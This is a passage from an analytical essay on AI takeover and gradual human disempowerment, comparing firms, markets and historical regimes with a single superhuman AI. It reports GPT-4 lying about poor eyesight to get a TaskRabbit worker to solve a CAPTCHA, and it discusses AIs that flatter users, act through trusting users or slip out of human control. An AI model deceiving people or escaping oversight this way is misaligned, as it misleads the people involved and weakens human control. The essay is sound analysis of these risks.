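Slave economies depended on people who needed food and rest and who objected to their treatment, but who could not quit or vote. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among the enslaved generally exceeded births, and for a long time planters replaced those who died by buying more people from Africa. These economies could keep running without any particular worker surviving, as long as there were enough workers overall. After Britain banned the trade in 1807, British planters had a stronger reason to keep mothers and infants alive, because they could no longer import replacements. They still kept people enslaved until Parliament ended slavery in the 1830s.

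People who objected could occasionally bring down the whole system. Around half a million people were enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue when a revolt broke out in 1791, and the war that followed ended with an independent Haiti in 1804. But this took thirteen years, an enormous number of people died, and slavery lasted decades longer elsewhere in the Americas.

The Nazi state is a harder case, because most of the people who carried out its crimes could have objected and did not. The historian Raul Hilberg found that the German railways charged the SS a third-class group fare for the Jews they carried to the death camps, with half fares for young children. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied a police battalion of about 500 men whose commander, before their first massacre in 1942, offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted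 before the shooting began. Others dropped out later, but most of the men kept killing.

Protest had some effect when the victims had relatives and clergy who could speak for them. Hitler officially halted the gassing of disabled patients in August 1941 after public protests, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. Jews had far less protection, and the regime murdered many of them even though it badly needed their labour for the war.

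A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, argues that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens because they needed them. The Khmer Rouge is a large exception. It caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth to a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, even though its economy depended almost entirely on farm labour.

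Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human systems have committed genocide, but they claim that such systems have remained dependent on people and eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. This is partly right, but foreign armies ended both the Nazi and the Khmer Rouge regimes. If the whole world economy came to work against people, there would be no outside country to intervene.

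The premise therefore holds in a weak form. A system's reliance on human parts protects the people it needs and cannot easily replace or terrorise. It does much less for minorities, foreigners and anyone else whom the other people in the system are willing to harm. Even so, a regime that has to feed its soldiers and persuade its clerks is constrained in a way that a fully automated one would not be.

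### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and loses its human parts one at a time. At first, the inventor wants technology to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the profit for another reason.

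1. The company replaces the inventor with a program that designs batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each change raises profits.
2. An investment fund run by software buys the company from its human shareholders.
3. The company stops selling batteries for family cars and sells them for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.
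4. The same thing happens throughout the economy.

Such an economy could build mines, roads and robot factories and have excellent growth statistics, but it might no longer produce anything for anybody.

Alexander raises the main objection himself. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. The chain of ownership should likewise end with people, whom he calls the "stockholders of last resort". In theory, two companies could trade forever without a human customer, if one made mining robots out of steel and the other used the robots to mine and make more steel. But nobody has a reason to fund this, so he thinks it would have to happen by accident.

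One kind of accident is drift. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no customer wants. If each layer preserves 99% of the purpose passed to it, only about 37% of the original is left after a hundred layers. Alexander also mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. That loop was harmless because the sellers still needed a person to buy the book. A commenter on his essay applies similar reasoning to the whole scenario, arguing that companies can replace managers and investors but billions of consumers would remain, and that the economy can only automate as fast as people put AI in charge.

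Alexander worries more about companies that people still own. Companies today look for loopholes in the law and sometimes capture their regulators, but they consist of people with at least some scruples. An automated company would have only the scruples that somebody managed to program into it, and one told to maximise shareholder value might even sacrifice its shareholders. Regulating business would therefore become the same problem as aligning AI. He gives the example of a ride-sharing program that takes digital currency and pays strangers for computer time, which would keep running even if the police arrested its author.

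He doesn't expect the future to look like this, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario would require a slower takeoff.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues discuss that slower scenario, which they call gradual disempowerment. People lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. This can happen if each company, government and consumer just does what benefits it most at the time. It doesn't require an AI that seeks power or an accidental loop like Alexander's.

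People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this connection for several reasons. Companies can copy AI workers quickly, run them without sleep, and avoid minimum wages and payroll taxes. Companies that check every AI decision lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the change harder to reverse.

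As wages shrink, people account for a smaller share of spending, and companies turn to other customers. People might still live well for a long time on dividends or state benefits while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some necessities become unaffordable. Wages might also rise for years and then collapse before machines can do every job, so a strong labour market would be poor evidence that people are safe.

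The cultural mechanism concerns which ideas survive. Ideas, customs and stories have always depended on people to remember and repeat them. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who read it. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data. Later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

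States depend on people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police (who can refuse orders), and to interpret the law as officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and so needs its citizens less. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would also make a government less afraid of protest and of its own army. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to draft and explain laws.

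Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to repair an unhealthy economy often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend completely on the government, which no longer depends on them. Companies can also influence the state instead of being corrected by it, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both law and public opinion.

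"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent them. It predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the more people will try to get around it. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence.

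### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, they will compete with copies of themselves until they earn barely enough to pay for their own computing, and governments could tax whatever is left. The natural result is that a small group of people becomes extremely rich. He thinks the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, assuming engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

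Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. His example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights. People who live entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on if they lost their property, unlike workers who lose their savings but can go back to work.

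In a reply to Davidson, *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people can own something in name only. Britain's tax office still collects money for His Majesty, who has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so British kings did not lose their power without noticing. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by polite surrenders elsewhere.

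People would also still have legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes running AI agents through corporations with human owners, and answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote matters only if officials and police act on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people keep their formal authority but have permanently lost their actual influence.

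Rentier states are the best available evidence on this point, but the evidence is mixed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, but their citizens lack political power. Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. This favours acting early, as the paper recommends. But Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed people's work.

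Davidson's strongest objection is that if engineers can align AI, the leaders of the main governments and AI companies will have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them when they are about to lose control. These leaders are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and have strong reasons to cooperate. Because they would lose control gradually, they would also have time to respond.

Kulveit's side replies that leaders already have access to good advice and often choose bad advisers. It also matters whom an assistant serves. A government's AI that is loyal to the institution may leave the government's human leader with little to do but sign documents, while one that is loyal to the president personally could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Competition could also tempt people into deals that give them, for example, a hundred years of wealth and power and then let their AI do as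 it pleases.

Advice also changes the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains the ability to act through its user as quickly as the user stops questioning it. A test before release might show that no single answer can do much harm, but the user may later follow hundreds of answers without checking them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win and their human members mostly accept what the AI suggests, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

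Davidson tried to build the best version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them, and anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert over 99% of the value to their own ends. He still considers this unlikely, since millions of AI researchers could work on the misalignment in the meantime. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence.

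The argument seems strong for people who work for a living and own little, which is most of humanity. It is much weaker for those who own or control the machines. They might lose control too, but probably because the machines were misaligned, which is the older worry about AI.

### Replacement by late 2026

Software is probably the industry where AI has taken over the most work. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% a year later, and human developers review the code. The rest of the industry seems to be behind Google. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

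Writing code is only part of the job, however. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind was still well short in October 2026 of its alert thresholds for AI that does machine-learning research. But in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. By the newspaper's account, AI helps scientists to design, train and debug new systems, so people are still part of the process.

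Other laboratories may be further along. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance that this met its strict definition of the milestone, largely because of doubts about whether the system was autonomous.

The remaining human work can become a bottleneck. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes a study of coding agents in which requests for review nearly doubled, reviews took 49% longer, and the delay cancelled out the time programmers had saved writing code. The bottleneck gives reviewers some power for now, because nothing ships without them. It also gives their employers a strong reason to automate or skip the reviews, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

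AI agents have also begun to hire people for work they can't do. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them book people for physical tasks such as collecting a parcel or taking photographs. The journalist Reece Rogers offered his services there for *Wired* and found mostly publicity jobs for AI start-ups, so at least part of the demand came from people with something to advertise.

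Workers can refuse such jobs, but they may not know what a job is for or who wants it done. In a 2023 safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether the model was a robot. It replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

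## What organised people cannot do that a single AI might

An organisation made of people is also limited by how fast people think and how they communicate. An aircraft maker can hire another thousand engineers, but each will still think at human speed and share ideas through speech and writing. An AI might have neither limit, in which case even a very good firm would be a poor guide to its abilities.

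### Airliners and Go

Yudkowsky made the most detailed comparison of organised people with a single AI, on Arbital. He sorts tasks by how well they split into pieces that many people can work on at once. Designing an airliner splits well, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the brakes. He therefore rates a company like Boeing as strongly superhuman at such tasks.

The work of playing the board game Go is hard to divide among people. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when Go programs were still much weaker than professional players. The company could pick the strongest player on its staff, but advice from other employees would probably add little, and the company would lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion instead, it would play about as well as the champion and no better.

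Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. He offers no data, and the claim would be hard to check because outsiders rarely see the plans a company rejected. But the reasoning is plausible. If a company is considering a merger, lawyers can read the contracts while accountants check the books, but somebody still has to weigh it all together.

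He also argues that a company's ideas all come from people, so an outsider could usually think of them too, unless the company's researchers have discovered something that nobody else knows. A superintelligence, however, might use tactics that no human has ever imagined.

### Kasparov against the world

Yudkowsky's real example is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played white against anyone who wanted to vote on black's moves over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each pair of moves took two days. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves for black, and the voters argued on a bulletin board. Black then played the move with the most votes, even if it didn't have a majority.

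The organisers worried that the game would be a farce, because Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996. This crowd did much better. On move 10 it played a queen move that nobody had tried in a recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers, had found it. She also kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the bulletin board, which saved people from repeating each other's work. Stronger players, including the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began to send her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

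Computers later proved that the position after black's 50th move was a draw with best play. Four moves later, the voters advanced a pawn on Krush's advice and gave Kasparov a forced win. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have kept the draw. Kasparov announced a forced checkmate after his 62nd move, and on 22 October, four months after the game began, 51% of the voters chose to resign. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

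The result fits Yudkowsky's view, since tens of thousands of people with chess programs could not beat one man. But it was a single close game, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other strong players and read the crowd's bulletin board during the game. The contrast with 1996 also suggests that good organisation can make a crowd play much better. It is hard to tell whether this crowd played better than its best member, because Khalifman won a version of the world championship that same August.

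### When more people don't save time

Firms can finish large jobs sooner than individuals can, but they are slow to respond to a single request, such as a letter. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes throughput, the amount of work that gets through a system in a given time, from latency, the time it takes one item to get through. Sending a hard disk by post has the same high throughput and high latency as a firm, since it can move an enormous amount of data but the first byte takes days to arrive.

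Suppose a task would take one person 100 days. Ten of those days consist of steps that must follow one another, and people can divide the other 90 days of work in any way they like. With n people, the task takes 10 + 90/n days:

| Who does the work | Days |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 100 |
| 9 people | 20 |
| 90 people | 11 |
| 900 people | 10.1 |
| One mind that runs 100 times faster | 1 |

However many people the firm hires, the work never goes more than ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of a task must happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s. This limit doesn't apply to the fast mind, because it speeds up the sequential steps too. Real firms do worse than the table shows, because 900 people also have to spend time telling each other what they are doing.

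The fast mind's advantage depends on what the sequential steps are. If the ten days are spent waiting for concrete to set, thinking faster doesn't shorten them, and the fast mind needs 10.9 days, barely less than the 90 people need. The advantage is therefore largest in work that is almost entirely thought. AISafety.info gives the examples of programming an operating system in one minute and playing great chess at one second per move, neither of which any number of people could do.

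### The best of a thousand ideas

A group can also try to think better by asking everyone for an idea and keeping the best one. Miles built a simple model of this. He assumed that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, which means that about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea:

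| Number of ideas | Standard deviations above average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 197 |
| 8 billion, or one from everybody alive | 6.4 | 228 |

The best of a thousand people's ideas is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the human average, and the best of a million is only about 1.6 higher. (Miles reports a score of about 135 for a thousand people, which is too low for the spread he says he used, but his point about diminishing returns holds.) If an AI's ordinary ideas were five standard deviations above the human average, its first suggestion would typically be about as good as the best of a million human ideas.

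As Miles points out, the model overestimates groups, partly because it assumes that people's ideas are independent. Colleagues often went to similar schools and read the same books. If half the variation in quality came from things they all share, the best of a thousand ideas would be only 2.3 standard deviations above average.

The model also assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. Suppose a board rates a thousand proposals, and its ratings correlate at 0.5 with their true quality. The proposal it rates highest will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, about as good as the one a perfect judge would pick from twelve.

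Miles gives move 37 as an example of an idea that people would fail to recognise. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A professional commentator thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. If an employee of the Go-playing company had suggested the move, its experts would almost certainly have turned it down.

However, people can often judge a solution they couldn't have found. A customer who cannot design a phone can still tell whether one works. Miles replies that testing can be a very expensive way to judge. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but judging the blueprints in advance takes much the same skill as drawing them. A firm is therefore most limited in decisions that it can make only once and cannot test cheaply.

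### Fifteen cats in a market

A commenter on the LessWrong post behind the reassuring version described a market of fifteen housecats. The cats live behind walls and trade by dropping things down a chute, which opens if the cat on the other side pays enough treats. A cat's brain has about 10 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a human brain has about 150 trillion, so the fifteen cats together have about as many synapses as one person.

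The market would help the cats. They could specialise, perhaps with one hunting while another explores, and the cleverest cat would probably end up with the most treats and influence. But they would never learn abstract mathematics, which a person can. The commenter attributes this to bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between the parts of a system in a given time. Very little information gets through a chute, and competing traders also have reasons to hide what they know, whereas a human brain is one closely connected whole. The commenter expects AI to surpass human markets for the same reason.

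People exchange information slowly compared with the parts of a single brain. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, whereas around 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves. A price carries even less information than a sentence. That is enough to tell a cannery that tin has become scarce. The limit matters more when one researcher has half of an idea and a stranger has the other half, because neither can put a price on something they don't yet understand.

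Another participant objected that a market can be intelligent without communicating with an observer, just as the pyramids show that their builders were intelligent. The commenter answered that the bottleneck is between the traders, who must exchange offers for the market to exist.

The example has a bigger weakness. The cats have as many synapses as the human but only about a ninth as many nerve cells, and their brains are also structured differently. An elephant's brain is a single connected whole and weighs about three times as much as a person's, but elephants can't do algebra either. So the cats may fail more because they have cat brains than because of the chute. A human market, by contrast, includes people who can already do mathematics and explain it to each other. The example does make it plausible that trade cannot turn many weak minds into one strong mind, but it doesn't show how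 large the gap between a human market and an AI would be.

### DeepMind's list and its bar

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. They compare machines with human brains, and the last column of the table extends the comparison to firms.

| Advantage | In an AI | Nearest equivalent in a firm |
|---|---|---|
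| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds | Employees can read many books at once, but each of them then knows only one |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power can speed up sequential as well as parallel thinking | Hiring speeds up only the parallel part |
| Working memory and memorisation | A model can keep far more in mind than a person and can memorise large parts of the internet | Files and databases, which somebody has to search |
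| Substrate independence | A program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running | A firm can replace its staff, but cannot move an employee's mind to a faster brain |
| Lossless replication | Copies have the same memories as the original, and owners can store, pause and restart them | Training, which takes months or years and passes on only part of what the teacher knows |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | What one copy learns can go directly into the training of the others | Meetings, manuals and conversation |

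Firms have a weak version of most of these advantages, which helps to explain why they outperform individuals. They have no equivalent of faster sequential thinking and only a very poor substitute for copying, since a company with one brilliant engineer can't get ten thousand equally good ones within days.

The report also gives two advantages of biology. Brains may use less energy, because analogue computation can be more efficient in principle. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that limited bandwidth can also be useful, because people can say so little in a minute that they have to build deep models of the world and of each other to communicate at all. A machine with plenty of bandwidth might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give AI models many of these abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

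Their definition of superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must do so across virtually all areas of human activity, and it should also be at least about ten times faster. A firm made of people is at best one of the groups that the system has to beat, and real firms are less well coordinated than the imaginary group. The conclusion that today's corporations are not superintelligent therefore follows from the choice of definition.

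Genewein and colleagues allow the system that meets the threshold to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it need not be a single mind in the everyday sense. Such a system would have the advantages of a very large organisation as well as those in the table, so it would also be strong at the kind of work that firms do best.

### Thought as a social product

Some people reject the contrast between a group and a single mind. They argue that individual thought is itself a social product, because people get their language, their methods and most of their ideas from others. AISafety.info uses Einstein to argue the opposite. It says that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a higher level. But Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had founded in the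 1850s, and he learned it with the help of a former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

The reply is right that Einstein's abilities came from society, but he still differed from other physicists, who could read the same books. This social origin doesn't limit AI either, because language models also learn from what people have written, and they can read far more of it than Einstein could.

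The reply is more convincing as a point about time. Miles's model has only one round of ideas, but real groups build on their best results. Suppose a thousand people each propose an idea, and then each propose an improvement to the best one. If the second round adds as much as the first, the group ends up about 6.5 standard deviations above the original average. Two thousand ideas over two rounds then do slightly better than eight billion ideas in one. This is too optimistic, because improvements usually get harder to find, but it helps explain how people with ordinary brains built modern science.

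A commenter on the AISafety.info article argues that minds merely working side by side gain little, but that a sufficiently clever organisation might emulate a greater mind and match its depth or even its speed. Matching its depth seems possible in principle, given enough rounds of work, but matching its speed doesn't, at least where each step has to pass through a person, because a chain can't react faster than its slowest part. Rounds also have to follow one another, so a mind that thinks a hundred times faster could get through many more of them in the same time.

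Better tools complicate the comparison further. DeepMind was founded in 2010, the year of Yudkowsky's imaginary Go contest, and six years later its program beat Lee Sedol. So a company did find a way to play Go better than any person, by building a machine. Genewein and colleagues chose the technology of 2010 to rule this out, since otherwise a group of people could meet any standard by inventing a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

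They also considered defining an AI as superintelligent once it performs about as well alone as with a large group of people. They set this definition aside, partly because people would still have to decide which results are worth having. But it is a good way to judge the claim that organised people will keep up by using AI, because that claim holds only while the people add something to what the AI can do alone.

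### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a recent test. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Proving this became the most famous open problem in the subject. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

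The release contained 17 million lines of code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he also successfully checked the proof and a generalised version that it also establishes.

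Alpöge says he saw how two quite different ideas fitted together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. He says Claude then did much of the rest, in areas of mathematics where he has little mastery. The first step he dates was on 6 October, about six weeks before the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

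We would expect this from the bandwidth argument. Mathematicians collectively had much or all of the necessary knowledge, but it was spread over many specialists, and no one person could use it all at once. They also had 167 years and plenty of motivation. But tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts never worked full-time on this one problem, so the proof doesn't establish that Claude would meet DeepMind's standard even here. It is still a strong example of an AI and one person doing what a whole profession had failed to do.

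Lean also removes one of the limits that Miles describes in firms, the need for someone to recognise a good idea. A computer could certify the proof before anyone understood it. Most of firms' decisions cannot be checked this way. If a board received a brilliant merger plan that it did not understand, it would have no way to know that the plan was right.

The length of the proof is weaker evidence of superhuman thought than it looks. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge called his earlier figure of more than 250,000 a joke. Alpöge also said most of the material was probably unnecessary. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, five days after the release, and also passed Rubinstein's checks. People are already using AI to understand the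 argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with Claude and two other models, though it rests on thirteen statements it doesn't prove outright.

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof of the generalised hypothesis made without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months, and Vakil said it looked good so far. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If the proof can be repaired, one person will have reached the same result without AI at almost the same time, and the case would be better evidence of Claude's speed than of any ability that people lack.

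Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the intelligence it requires might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Both could be right, since an AI could be dangerous in some fields and poor in others.

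### Forecasting contests

Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems would be solved by the end of 2026. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

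Forecasting is a useful second test because it concerns the everyday world, and because groups are good at it. Individual errors partly cancel out when people pool their estimates. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

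| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time. When Wilson ranked every professional and every bot separately, professionals still took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

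The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, went better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on 20 August and a person in second. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won it.

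AI now forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters and small teams of them. Neither contest tested it against a large, well-run organisation, such as an intelligence agency with its own sources. The scores also don't account for speed or low cost, which would give a bot an advantage if someone needed ten thousand forecasts by the evening.

Groups of bots have problems of organisation too. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the combined team scored 12.1 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots alone.

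## What economic growth says about the speed of an AI takeoff

Many of the advantages an AI has over a firm, such as fast thought and easy copying, would also help with AI research. The main question about takeoff is how much they would speed that research up. Economic history is an obvious place to look for an answer, because people have used the economy's products to make better ones for thousands of years. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this record is one of the few concrete guides we have, but Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little from it about a mind that can redesign itself.

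### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* starts from diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so greatly improving one part usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Most progress therefore consists of many small gains, and Hanson says most of these come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. In a large system the small gains average out, so the world economy should improve more smoothly than anything else people have made. Between 1950 and 2003 it did grow fairly steadily, and no single technology had much visible effect on the figures.

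Over a much longer period, he sees a few eras of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast | 10 so far |

(The figure for hunter-gatherers is for population, since nobody can measure their output.)

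If another jump of this size comes, Hanson expects the world economy to double every week to every month. His arithmetic seems slightly off, because dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. A week to a month would fit an economy that now doubles every five years or so. If the jump came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he thinks the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from the trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

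Diminishing returns would prevent a breakthrough in one small sector from causing such a jump. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most human work might cause one. Hanson's preferred candidate is the brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Growth would accelerate even if no emulation were smarter than the person it copied, because a factory can produce workers much faster than families can raise them, and computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows.

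Hanson forecasts growth that is fast by any historical standard, but he expects the whole economy to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky worries that one machine or project could leave everyone else behind.

The evidence for the pattern is thin because it rests on two jumps, one of them in prehistory, and Hanson himself says the earlier eras are more speculative. His dates for the next jump are weaker still, because they depend on how long the industrial era lasts. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next jump is already overdue. If the industrial era lasts 16 doublings, as he thinks an earlier era of growing animal brains did, the jump comes around 2075.

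### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. ("Foom" is slang for a takeoff in which an AI improves itself extremely fast.) Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use them to make more, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

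Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team went on to develop the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and in 1968 it demonstrated them to a thousand astonished professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have visited the future, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

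Yudkowsky answered that the difference lies in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain, which still does most of the work. An AI that writes a better learning algorithm might improve its own ability to write algorithms. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do.

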